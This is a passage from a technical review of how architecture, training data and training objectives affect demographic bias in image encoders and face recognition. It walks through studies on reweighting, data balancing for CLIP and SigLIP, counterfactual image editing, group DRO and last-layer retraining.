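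The papers on Meta's later encoders report less about fairness. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a similar label test on 2,955 faces. The model gave no non-human labels, and its only two crime labels were for pictures with prison-like bars in the background. In their fairness analysis of DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues report accuracy only by income and region, not by gender, age or skin tone.

The income and region figures come from Dollar Street, a collection of 16,073 pictures of household objects from 289 homes in 54 countries. The table lists the published accuracies and adds a ratio of error rates.

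| Encoder | Low income (%) | High income (%) | Gap (points) | Low-income errors ÷ high-income errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class labels | 48.3 | 77.9 | 29.6 | 2.3 |
| SEER, larger network | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 3.3 |

Newer encoders are more accurate for both income groups. The gap in percentage points has shrunk, but the ratio of error rates has grown because errors on objects from rich homes fell faster. These encoders differ in data, objective and size, so we can't tell from the table what caused the improvement. The DINOv2 paper's text also reports larger differences than its table supports. It gives the drop from Europe to Africa as 25.7%, but the accuracies in the table, 89.7% and 74.0%, give a relative drop of 17.5%, which agrees with the figure Siméoni and colleagues report for the same model.

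### Twenty-nine architectures

*Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, a 2022 study of face recognition, makes the strongest claim about architecture, that "biases are actually inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues trained 29 architectures to recognise people in gender-balanced subsets of two image collections, CelebA and VGGFace2. They used 9 to 13 combinations of loss function, learning rate and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) for each architecture, with 355 runs in total.

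To test a network, they compared each photograph with all the others. Its rank is the number of photographs of other people that are closer to it than the nearest photograph of the same person. A rank of 0 is a correct match, and anything higher is an error. Rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks of men's and women's photographs:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|D_m|}\sum_{x\in D_m}\mathrm{Rank}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\mathrm{Rank}(x)\right|$$

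Suppose four men's photographs have ranks of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and four women's have ranks of 0, 0, 1 and 7. The averages are 1 and 2, so the disparity is 1. A few very bad matches can dominate the measure. If 10 of 100 men's photographs have a rank of 1, one of 100 women's has a rank of 300, and the rest have a rank of 0, the disparity is 2.9. Women appear worse off, although men have ten times as many errors.

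Among networks with an error rate below 30%, error and rank disparity were only weakly correlated, at 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. In a linear fit, error explains about 1% and 8% of the variation in disparity, respectively. The most accurate network is therefore not reliably the fairest. The number of parameters was not significantly related to fairness.

Dooley and colleagues then had software search for a better network. They started from a Dual Path Network (DPN), which had the lowest error on both collections, and replaced the three operations in its repeating block. With nine options for each operation, there were 729 possible designs, and the search also varied the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. The search produced three candidates for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. The researchers retrained these and the best ordinary networks from three random starts.

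| Collection | Network | Error (%) | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56 | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet | 4.09 | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | Swin | 5.47 | 0.38 |
| VGGFace2 | Found by the search (301) | 3.66 | 0.23 |
| CelebA | ArcFace | 11.30 | 4.6 |
| CelebA | Found by the search (680) | 3.22 | 1.96 |

The improvement in accuracy on CelebA would be much smaller if ArcFace's error were 4.35%, as the paper reports elsewhere. On VGGFace2, the searched network nearly tied with the DPN. It transferred better to AgeDB, a collection of faces of different ages, with 80% accuracy compared with 72% for the best DPN. The gap between its best- and worst-served age groups was also smaller, at 19 points instead of 21 or more.

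A classifier could identify a person's gender from the searched network's last layer only 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% for three DPNs. Dooley and colleagues treat this as a sign of fairness, but networks score higher on Goyal and colleagues' retrieval test when gender is easier to identify from their features. How easily gender can be identified doesn't show whether a product makes as many errors for men as for women.

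### Is the bias inherent in the architecture?

The experiment supports the conclusion that the combination of architecture, settings and data affects disparity, but not that bias is inherent in architectures. If it were, the same architectures should do well on different data. On CelebA, the networks with the best trade-offs between error and disparity included DPN, TNT, ReXNet, VoVNet and ResNets, but on VGGFace2 they included only DPN and ReXNet. VGGFace2 has over 3.1 million images and CelebA about 200,000, so some architectures may need more data than others to perform well on both sexes. The best settings also differed between architectures.

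Repeated runs of the same network can also differ widely in bias. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times per setting, mostly to predict incomes from US census data. They measured the gap between men and women in true and false positive rates. The gap varied widely when the order of the training examples changed, but hardly at all when only the starting weights changed. It also jumped between one pass through the data and the next, long after overall accuracy had settled. Ganesh and colleagues trace this to less stable predictions for under-represented groups. They suggest that developers who can train only once should measure the gap after many of the later passes and report the spread.

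Image encoders may vary more or less between runs than that small network, but some of the architectures Dooley and colleagues tested, including VoVNet and DenseNet, had very large standard errors over three runs. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. If a network's disparity had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the interval would be about ±0.12, three times the difference between the DPN and the searched network on VGGFace2.

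The lowest disparity in the study also looks like luck. A correction that changes some training labels reduced the disparity of one of the networks found for CelebA from 2.18 to 0.03, but more than doubled the disparity of the other two.

Dooley and colleagues also cite untrained networks as evidence that bias is built in. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, 2022) tested two architectures with random weights on a balanced set of CelebA photographs, using ten random starts. Both recognised men better than women. Training data cannot explain this, because the networks were untrained, but the test photographs could, since women's more varied hairstyles could cause missed matches even with random features. Cherepanova and colleagues leave the cause open. Architecture would be a more likely cause if some untrained networks favoured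 men and others favoured women on the same photographs.

Their trained networks give better evidence on how the effects of architecture and data compare. MobileFaceNet was more accurate for both sexes than two sizes of ResNet and had a smaller gap between the sexes in percentage points, but the ratio of women's errors to men's was similar in all three networks. When the researchers changed the training set to about 10% men and 90% women, the gap closed for every network.

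No independent replication of the architecture search seems to have appeared, and results from related work are mixed. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), deeper networks had higher average accuracy and less variation in accuracy between groups. But for networks trained with ArcFace, the disparities in false matches and false non-matches grew with depth, so whether a deeper network is fairer depends on the measure. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) supports the idea that design matters. Its search found networks that were fairer than standard ones on several measures, even when the standard ones had the same data processing and fairness-aware training.

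*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) suggests how architecture might contribute to bias in software that detects people holding up a photograph or mask to fool a camera. Convolutional networks, including ResNets, rely heavily on fine texture, and ordinary lighting may reveal less texture in darker skin. Vision transformers rely more on overall shape, so they might be fairer. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and cites a warning that transformers are not automatically fairer.

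### Shrinking a trained network

Developers often compress a network so that it can run on a phone. Pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, and quantisation stores each weight with less precision. Both change the model but not the training images.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues tested both methods on CelebA, removing between 30% and 99% of the weights. They compared groups of 30 compressed and uncompressed networks to separate the effect of compression from variation between runs. Overall accuracy changed little, but errors rose much more on a small set of images, in which under-represented groups were more common. Removing weights may erase what a network has memorised about rare cases before it affects common ones, though this explanation needs direct testing.

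Moderate pruning may be safe if done carefully. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks pruned to less than 10% of their weights could match the originals in accuracy without a substantial increase in bias. More extreme pruning did increase bias, as the networks became less certain of their answers. The researchers used long training runs because these gave higher accuracy and lower bias, so a developer who prunes quickly may get worse results. An audit should test the compressed version that users will receive.

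### How much comes from the model

The effects of data, objective and architecture on bias depend on each other, so no fixed share of bias comes from the model. In the retrieval test by Goyal and colleagues, changing the objective moved the gender gap by 7 points with ImageNet pictures, but the change might have been much larger or smaller with Instagram pictures. When the data are fixed, the objective can clearly change which associations an encoder has, and sometimes reverse them. The evidence that one architecture is fairer than another is weaker, because it comes from few datasets and few repeated runs.

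A developer who cannot change the data may still be able to reduce bias by comparing several encoders on the product's own task and choosing the least biased. The comparison should include at least a few training runs of each encoder, or of the probe if the encoder is frozen. If two runs of one encoder differ in bias as much as two different encoders do, choosing between the encoders will not reliably reduce it.

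## Reducing bias by changing the training data

A developer who has traced a bias to the training data can collect more images, weight some images more heavily than others, remove images, or create new ones by editing or generating them. Reweighting the images takes the least work because it requires only group labels for the existing images.

### Giving rare images more weight

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of people at work. Of the 40 nurses, 36 are women, and of the 60 engineers, 12 are women. Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a number that depends on the person's group $s$ and the label $y$:

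$$w(s,y)=\frac{p(s)\,p(y)}{p(s,y)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the group's share of the images, $p(y)$ is the label's share, and $p(s,y)$ is the share with both. Male nurses make up 4% of the photographs. If sex and job were unrelated, they would make up 0.52 × 0.40, or 20.8%, so each photograph of a male nurse gets a weight of 20.8/4, or 5.2.

| | Photographs | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 36 | 0.53 | 19.2 |
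| Male nurses | 4 | 5.2 | 20.8 |
| Female engineers | 12 | 2.4 | 28.8 |
| Male engineers | 48 | 0.65 | 31.2 |

After weighting, women make up 48% of each job, so sex no longer predicts the job. But the four photographs of male nurses now count as about 21. If two of those men have beards, they count as about ten bearded nurses, and the network may learn that beards go with nursing. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 48 for this set, so the weighted data are about as informative as 48 equally weighted photographs.

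*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways to reach the same balance, such as copying images from small groups or removing images from large ones. Removing images can be wasteful. In the example, a developer would have to discard 68 of the 100 photographs to make women half of the people shown in each job.

Reweighting the training images can also have little effect on a large network, because a network that memorises every image fits them all whatever their weights. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite evidence that removing images tends to work better than reweighting. They add that memorising matters less for models like CLIP, which train on billions of examples and use each one only a few times.

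### Why balanced labels may not be enough

Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on pictures of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into small and large numbers. They added coloured noise to each picture, and the colour usually matched the answer. The network relied on the colour and got 38% right in its worst group. After the researchers balanced the colours, worst-group accuracy rose to 84%.

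The method failed on slightly harder tasks. With an added green cross whose position also correlated with the answer, balancing only the noise gave a worst-group accuracy of 56%. Worst-group accuracy was 0% when the noise colour depended on both the digit and the balanced factor. A uniform that only female nurses wear would cause the same problem. After a developer balanced the sexes, the uniform would still identify nurses, and a network that relied on it would fail to recognise male nurses.

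Results on photographs of people fell between these extremes. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in CelebA. Training on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84% on the same balanced test. They suspect that some other attribute, which nobody had balanced, still linked hair colour to gender. Such attributes are also a likely reason why networks can amplify gender associations even after a developer balances the labels.

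### The largest test on CLIP

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of balancing found for image-text models, training more than 150 versions of CLIP. They define two biases in the data. Group imbalance is the largest difference between a group's actual share and its target share $\pi_k$:

$$\max_k\left|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[s_k]\right|$$

The value $s_k$ is 1 if an example shows group $k$ and 0 otherwise, so its average $\mathbb{E}[s_k]$ is the group's share. Association bias compares how often a label $y_r$ occurs inside and outside a group:

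$$\max_{k,r}\left|\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\right|$$

The set of 100 photographs has a group imbalance of 0.02 when the target is half women. Its association bias is 0.67, because 75% of the women are nurses but 8% of the men are. Reweighting reduces the association bias to 0 and leaves the group imbalance at 0.02. To measure the same biases in a model, the researchers replace the shares in the data with the model's average probabilities.

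Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), reduces both biases at once. It gives each example a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping that example, and looks for weights that satisfy two conditions for every group and label:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right|\le\epsilon_D,\qquad\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right|\le\epsilon_R$$

Suppose every picture shows one person and the target is half women. Each woman adds $0.5q$ to the average on the right and each man subtracts $0.5q$, so the average is zero when the total weights of women and men are equal. The condition on the left requires the same balance among pictures with a given label, such as nurses. The tolerances $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_R$ allow small departures from exact balance. M4 also keeps the weights as even as possible, and it penalises any remaining bias, so it still returns weights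 when no perfect solution exists.

M4 needs labels for gender and occupation, which the researchers obtained from the image with a classifier and from the caption with a word search. They kept the two sources separate because opposite associations could cancel out. If the images link a job to women and the captions link it to men, the combined labels may show no association, even though the image encoder and the text encoder would each learn one.

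Each model trained on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of web data. Some models used the original data, and others used data in which M4 had balanced gender and removed its correlation with occupations. In a third version of the data, M4 also removed gender's correlation with about 40 proxies, such as briefcases, computers and handcuffs. Proxies might matter because CLIP could associate pilots with men even after M4 has balanced the pictures of pilots. This could happen if other pictures link machines to men, since cockpits look like machines. M4 kept 90% of the examples, presumably because most web images don't show a person in one of the listed jobs.

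The researchers switched some models between original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of training to see how fast CLIP learns and unlearns each bias. Group imbalance depended mostly on the data used last. A final 10% of training on balanced data largely removed it, and a final 10% on the original data brought it back. A company that fine-tunes a balanced model on its own unbalanced photographs could therefore undo the correction without noticing.

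Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that training came first or last. A brief round of fine-tuning may therefore stop CLIP from defaulting to men when representing people, but leave most of its stereotypes about jobs in place. The researchers recommend training on balanced data from the start, but few organisations can afford to train such models.

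Balancing proxies reduced group imbalance further but made association bias worse, probably because M4 could not meet all the extra conditions at once and met the ones linking gender to occupations less closely. Adding every conceivable proxy is therefore a poor way to remove a specific stereotype.

Balanced data made models better at classifying objects but worse at matching images with captions. To balance the data, M4 had removed many pictures of people. About 40% of the images in COCO, a standard matching test, have captions that mention people, while few pictures in ImageNet, a standard classification test, have labels related to people. Removing pictures of people at random, without balancing anything, produced the same pattern. Keeping the pictures but replacing words such as "she" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones largely avoided the decline in matching. The decline therefore seems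 to come from having fewer pictures of people rather than from balancing itself.

### From SigLIP to SigLIP 2

The loss in matching also disappeared in a larger experiment with better data. The team trained SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, on 10 billion examples, after removing pairs whose captions fitted the images poorly. With balanced data, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of searches that placed the right COCO caption in the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

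Association bias fell but remained large. The researchers showed SigLIP one man and one woman and asked which was, for example, the nurse. For the most biased occupation on FairFace photographs, the gap between how often it chose the man and the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points, meaning it chose one sex about 65% of the time instead of about 69%. On the two other test sets, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5 points.

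Google DeepMind then used the same filters to reduce both biases in the training set, drawn from 10 billion images, for a public model. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report that group imbalance fell from 35.5% in a large version of SigLIP to 7.3% in the equivalent SigLIP 2. The older model matched more than 85% of random images to "men" rather than "women", while an imbalance of 7.3% corresponds to a split of about 57% to 43%.

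Balancing is the change aimed most directly at this bias, but SigLIP 2 also had new training objectives and more languages, which may explain part of the improvement. Tschannen and colleagues give no figure for association bias in their fairness results, and the earlier experiments suggest that this bias is harder to remove. They also found little or no benefit when they compared accuracy by household income and by region, which is unsurprising because balancing men and women does not add pictures of poorer homes.

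### Editing the missing pictures

If a training set has only four pictures of male nurses, software can make more by editing pictures of female nurses. A copy altered in one chosen attribute is called a counterfactual image. Ideally, the uniform, pose and hospital stay the same, so the network can't use the person's sex to recognise the job.

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, automated the whole process. A model that accepts images and text first lists keywords for every picture. For each class, their software then picks the keyword that is more common in that class than elsewhere and reveals most about it, measured by mutual information:

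$$\mathrm{MI}=H(Z)-H(Z\mid W)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about whether a picture belongs to the class, and $H(Z\mid W)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the keyword applies. Suppose half of 100 people are young, and "woman" applies to 45 of the young and 5 of the old. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits. If "snow" applies to only one person, who is young, its presence predicts youth perfectly, but its mutual information is only 0.01 bits, so the software ignores it.

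The measure does not distinguish unfair cues from legitimate ones. Grey hair, for instance, reveals a lot about age, and editing it out of every picture of an old person would remove useful evidence. A person should therefore review the chosen keywords.

BiasEdit then makes two edited copies of each picture. If the original shows a young woman, one copy might show a young man, which changes the unwanted cue, and the other an old woman, which changes the label. The network trains on the originals and the copies together. The table gives the network's accuracy on common images, which follow the pattern in the training data, and on exceptions, which break it.

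| Task (unwanted cue) | Exceptions, before → after (%) | Common images, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Young or old (sex) | 38.0 → 62.5 | 99.3 → 98.9 |
| Dog or cat (fur colour) | 20.0 → 59.0 | 97.3 → 96.9 |
| Landbird or waterbird | 21.7 → 58.3 | 95.1 → 91.5 |
| Doctor or nurse (sex) | 44.0 → 53.1 | 92.4 → 88.3 |

For the first three tasks, the original training sets contained no exceptions, so there were none for reweighting to upweight. The gains are large, and they don't come mainly from having more pictures, since a random sample of the edited set as big as the original worked almost as well for most tasks. The gain was much smaller for the doctor and nurse photographs, which came from LAION and are closer to what a developer would face. On these photographs, nearly a third of the narrowing of the gap came from worse results on common images.

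Editing also worked better than generating whole pictures from written descriptions. On the age task, the average of the two accuracies was 69% without correction, 81% with edited pictures and 62% with generated ones. The descriptions left out details such as the pose and camera angle, so the generated pictures differed from the originals in many ways besides sex or age. Even edited pictures don't work with every training method, as the mixed results of Brinkmann and colleagues showed.

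### Artificial pictures as a new shortcut

Editing or generating a picture leaves traces that a network can detect. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) explains how these traces can let a network stay biased even after the data is balanced. To balance the set of 100 photographs, a developer might add 32 artificial male nurses and 36 artificial female engineers. Every artificial man is then a nurse and every artificial woman an engineer. A network that detects the traces can apply this rule to the artificial pictures and still classify women as nurses and men as engineers in the real ones, which is right for 84 of the 100.

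They prove that no choice of added pictures can avoid this as long as real and artificial pictures differ, because sex still predicts the job in the real ones. Their solution is to train on balanced artificial pictures first and only then on real ones, so that the network never has both kinds to tell apart.

Qraitem and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of dogs and birds with misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 31% without artificial pictures, 49% or 60% with two ways of mixing them in, and 73% when the network trained first on artificial pictures and then on real photographs. Reversing that order lowered it to 60%. The network can still relearn the bias from the real photographs in the second stage, so the researchers suggest combining the method with a correction during training.

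BiasEdit mixes real and edited pictures, so it has this weakness too. In the age task, every real woman in the training set is young and every edited woman is old, so a network could judge a woman's age by whether her picture was edited. The network cannot have relied on that rule alone, since it improved on real exceptions, but the rule may explain some of the remaining gap. One precaution would be to run some ordinary pictures through the editor without changing the person's sex or age, so that traces of editing no longer predict anything.

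An image-editing method can also add its own stereotypes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that an earlier method for making faces look older put dark patches on some women's chins because it had linked age to beards. A network trained on those pictures could learn to associate dark chins with old women.

Automatic realism scores are unlikely to reveal errors in edited images. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) describes more than 1.2 million image-caption pairs with edits confined to part of each image. The edited images scored slightly lower for realism than real photographs, but some fully artificial images scored higher. People should inspect a sample of edits for every group, and the final test should use only real photographs.

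Edited images can also reveal shortcuts. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a test in which networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs from datasets with increasingly strong links between fluid and the X-ray view. Changing only the view altered the answer for 11% of images when there was no link and for 47% when the link was strongest, but ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. In a comparison of corrections under the strongest link, training with edited images cut the share of altered answers from 59% to 12%, a larger reduction than copying rare images achieved. This measure also relies on edited images, so it may favour networks trained on them.

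### Balanced faces, unequal matching

Many people assume that face matchers work worse for women because they train on fewer pictures of women. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested this by training the same network 42 times, once for each combination of two image collections, three loss functions and seven mixes of men and women. They measured how many true matches each network found at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

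Accuracy was still higher for men than for women in 22 of 24 comparisons after training on balanced data. In one of the other two, the network had failed for both sexes. The table gives results for the loss function and collection with the highest accuracy, tested on police photographs of white people. All five training sets had the same number of people and images.

| Men in the training set | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
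|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's missed matches (%) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Men's missed matches (%) | 9.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With equal numbers of men and women in the training data, women still had more than three times as many missed matches as men. Reducing men's share to 25% gave the smallest gap, but almost entirely because the network got worse for men. Closing a gap this way, without helping the worse-off group, is called levelling down.

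Balancing the data by removing pictures of men can even make face recognition less accurate for women. A network trained on the full collection, in which about two thirds of the images showed men, had a missed-match rate of 0.6% for women. Training on a balanced version with about 1.9 million fewer pictures of men raised that rate to 0.9%. The balanced version also left out some people whose sex a classifier could not determine, but the simplest explanation for the increase is that the network learns useful things about women's faces from men's.

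Hairstyles in the test photographs explain more of the gap in missed matches. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) reports how training on balanced data affected results on test pictures that showed the same amount of face for both sexes. Balancing brought men's and women's scores for pairs of different people closer together, but moved their scores for pairs of the same person further apart. A shortage of women in the training data may therefore contribute to the gap in false matches, though on the original test pictures balancing helped only for African Americans.

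### Whether to collect more photographs

New photographs of an under-served group add real variety, while reweighting adds none and editing can only imitate it. Sometimes a few photographs are enough. In the skin lesion experiments by Raumanns and colleagues, about 180 images of men prevented a gap. A developer can check whether a shortage of images is the problem by training once with half of the group's images and once with all of them. If the group's error rate is lower with all of them, more images will probably help. If it stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the labels, the lighting or the task.

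The main objection to collecting more pictures of an under-served group is privacy. Both of Albiero's training collections came from the web, where collectors seldom ask permission. Scraping more pictures would usually mean taking them without consent from the people the system already serves worst. Those people may not want a more accurate matcher either, since one that works better for Black women also makes it easier for police to track them.

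But refusing to collect the photographs does not protect anyone from a matcher that police already use. Black women would still face more false matches, so the objection applies most strongly to building or buying the system at all. If the system will run anyway, asking people for consent and paying them answers much of the objection, but it is expensive. Balancing Albiero's larger collection without removing any men would take about 1.9 million more pictures of women, which would cost about $137 million at the $74 per image that Sony spent on FHIBE. Training images need less careful labelling than FHIBE's, so the real cost would be lower, but still high for a change that Albiero's results suggest would not equalise accuracy.

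The case for collecting real images is stronger in medicine, where the patients whose scans are missing could benefit directly and a hospital may already have suitable images. The EU's rules on sensitive data still apply, but if synthetic scans failed to close the gap in a test on real patients, that result would help the hospital show that it needs real ones.

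## Reducing bias by changing how the model is trained

Developers can also leave the training images alone and change the objective, so that the network cannot lower its total loss by neglecting a small group. The methods differ mainly in how much group labeling they require. Some need a group label for every training image, while others need labels for only a small set of images or use the network's mistakes to find neglected images. In many of these experiments, a "group" combines an attribute with the correct label, as in "blond men".

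### With a group label for every training image

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. Sagawa and colleagues, who also built the Waterbirds test, worked out how to train large networks this way. Switching at every step to the group that is currently worst made training unstable, so their algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and shifts the weights gradually:

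$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

$L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. The numerators are $0.5e^{0.2}=0.61$ and $0.5e^{1.0}=1.36$, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, another step would give 0.17 and 0.83. In practice the second group's loss should fall as its weight grows, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

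At first the method did not improve accuracy for CelebA's blond men. Worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. The network had memorised the training images, so training loss was near zero for every group and no group stood out for the method to prioritise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training images. They either stopped training early or raised the usual penalty on large weights, by a factor of 1,000 for CelebA and 10,000 for Waterbirds.

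With the larger penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8% and 21.3%. Regularisation without group DRO can make the bias worse because a network that can't memorise every image has to get some wrong, and with ordinary training those errors fall mainly in the small groups.

Small groups were still easier to memorise than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. The best setting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, while $C=4$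 overcorrected and harmed performance on the larger groups.

A fairness penalty keeps the ordinary average loss $L$ and adds a charge for treating groups differently. A simple version compares the average scores of groups A and B:

$$\min_\theta\;L(\theta)+\lambda\,\bigl|\bar f_A-\bar f_B\bigr|$$

The weight $\lambda$ on the penalty sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to shrink the gap between the two groups' average outputs. This penalty pushes the network to give positive answers equally often in both groups, which is a poor aim if the groups' true rates differ. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men have wavy hair. A network that labels 40 people in each group as wavy-haired must make at least 20 mistakes per group. Comparing the groups' averages separately for people with and without wavy hair instead pushes the network towards equalised odds, which a perfect network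 would satisfy.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tried two penalties on this task, using CelebA. One, MCDP, made the rates of positive answers for men and women much more similar, but the lower of the two sexes' accuracies fell from 83.8% to 77.1%. The other, GapReg, narrowed the accuracy gap from 6.8 to 5.9 points by levelling down, making the network less accurate for both sexes.

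Adversarial training tries to remove the group from the embedding. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the group from the embedding, while the encoder learns to make it fail:

$$\min_{f,c}\;\max_h\;L_{\text{task}}\bigl(c(f(x)),y\bigr)-\lambda\,L_{\text{group}}\bigl(h(f(x)),s\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $c$ the classifier for the real task, $h$ the adversary and $s$ the group. The two aims conflict when the label is correlated with the group. In the previous section's set of 100 photographs of nurses and engineers, a person's sex can be guessed correctly from their job 84 times, so an embedding that identifies the job perfectly cannot hide the sex. The encoder may also learn embeddings from which the adversary it trained against cannot predict the group but another classifier can. A developer should therefore train a new probe on the finished embeddings to check whether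 it can predict the group.

An embedding can serve a group badly even if it hides who belongs to that group, for instance if the group's photographs are too dark. Tan and colleagues got mixed results with LAFTR, a method of this kind. When the task was to tell whether a person's face was visible in FACET's photographs, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 64.3% to 68.6%. On a collection of skin lesions, the AUC for the worse-served age group fell from 84.7% to 81.7%, and the gap between the age groups grew.

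### With few group labels or none

Labelling every training image is expensive, and Dehdashtian and colleagues note that image collections usually lack labels supplied by the people shown. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's mistakes in place of training labels. They train a first network briefly, collect the set $E$ of training images that it gets wrong, and train a second network that counts each of those images $\lambda$ times:

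$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Networks tend to learn a shortcut first, so their early mistakes should include many of the examples where the shortcut fails. The first round of training has to be short because a fully trained network might memorise everything and leave the set of mistakes, $E$, empty. The method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over two image tasks and two text tasks.

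Mislabeled images will also count as errors for the first network. If 1% of CelebA's training labels were wrong, about 1,600 images would be mislabeled, more than the 1,387 images of blond men, and training for the second network would emphasize both groups.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) starts from the finding that networks trained on Waterbirds had learned to recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background when it was there. A network trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on images of the birds against plain grey, almost as good as a network trained on balanced data. For a network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, the same change of background raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

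Suppose the last layer gives a background cue a weight of 3 and a bird cue a weight of 1, then adds them, where each cue is 1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. With weights of 0.2 and 1, the same picture would score 0.8 and be classified correctly, with no change to the encoder.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, freezes the encoder, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The new layer is in effect a probe trained on balanced data. The researchers fitted it ten times on different balanced subsets, with a penalty that favors using few features, and averaged the weights. They found that held-out images work better for this step than reused training images. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*,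 likewise trains the encoder and the classifier on separate parts of the data.

### Is the bias in the encoder or in the last layer?

These results suggest that in shortcut problems much of the bias is in the final layer's weights, where fixing it takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a follow-up study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group DRO.

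Training the last layer not to rely on the background or a person's sex doesn't remove that information from the embedding. This method is useful to anyone who trains probes on a shared encoder, but it doesn't help a product that compares embeddings directly, such as a search engine or a face matcher.

Results in the original paper also show limits to the claim. A network trained on ImageNet classified objects with misleading textures by shape 21% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on such images gave 81%, so at least some of the texture bias was in the encoder.

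Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, balanced the training of either the encoder or the classifier on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Where the problem was a shortcut, balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the encoder did not help. Where a group was rare but not tied to a label, balancing the encoder added 1.1 points and balancing the classifier made no difference. Neither helped with groups absent from training. A developer whose data has few dark-skinned patients is closer to the rare-group case, so the success on Waterbirds may not carry over.

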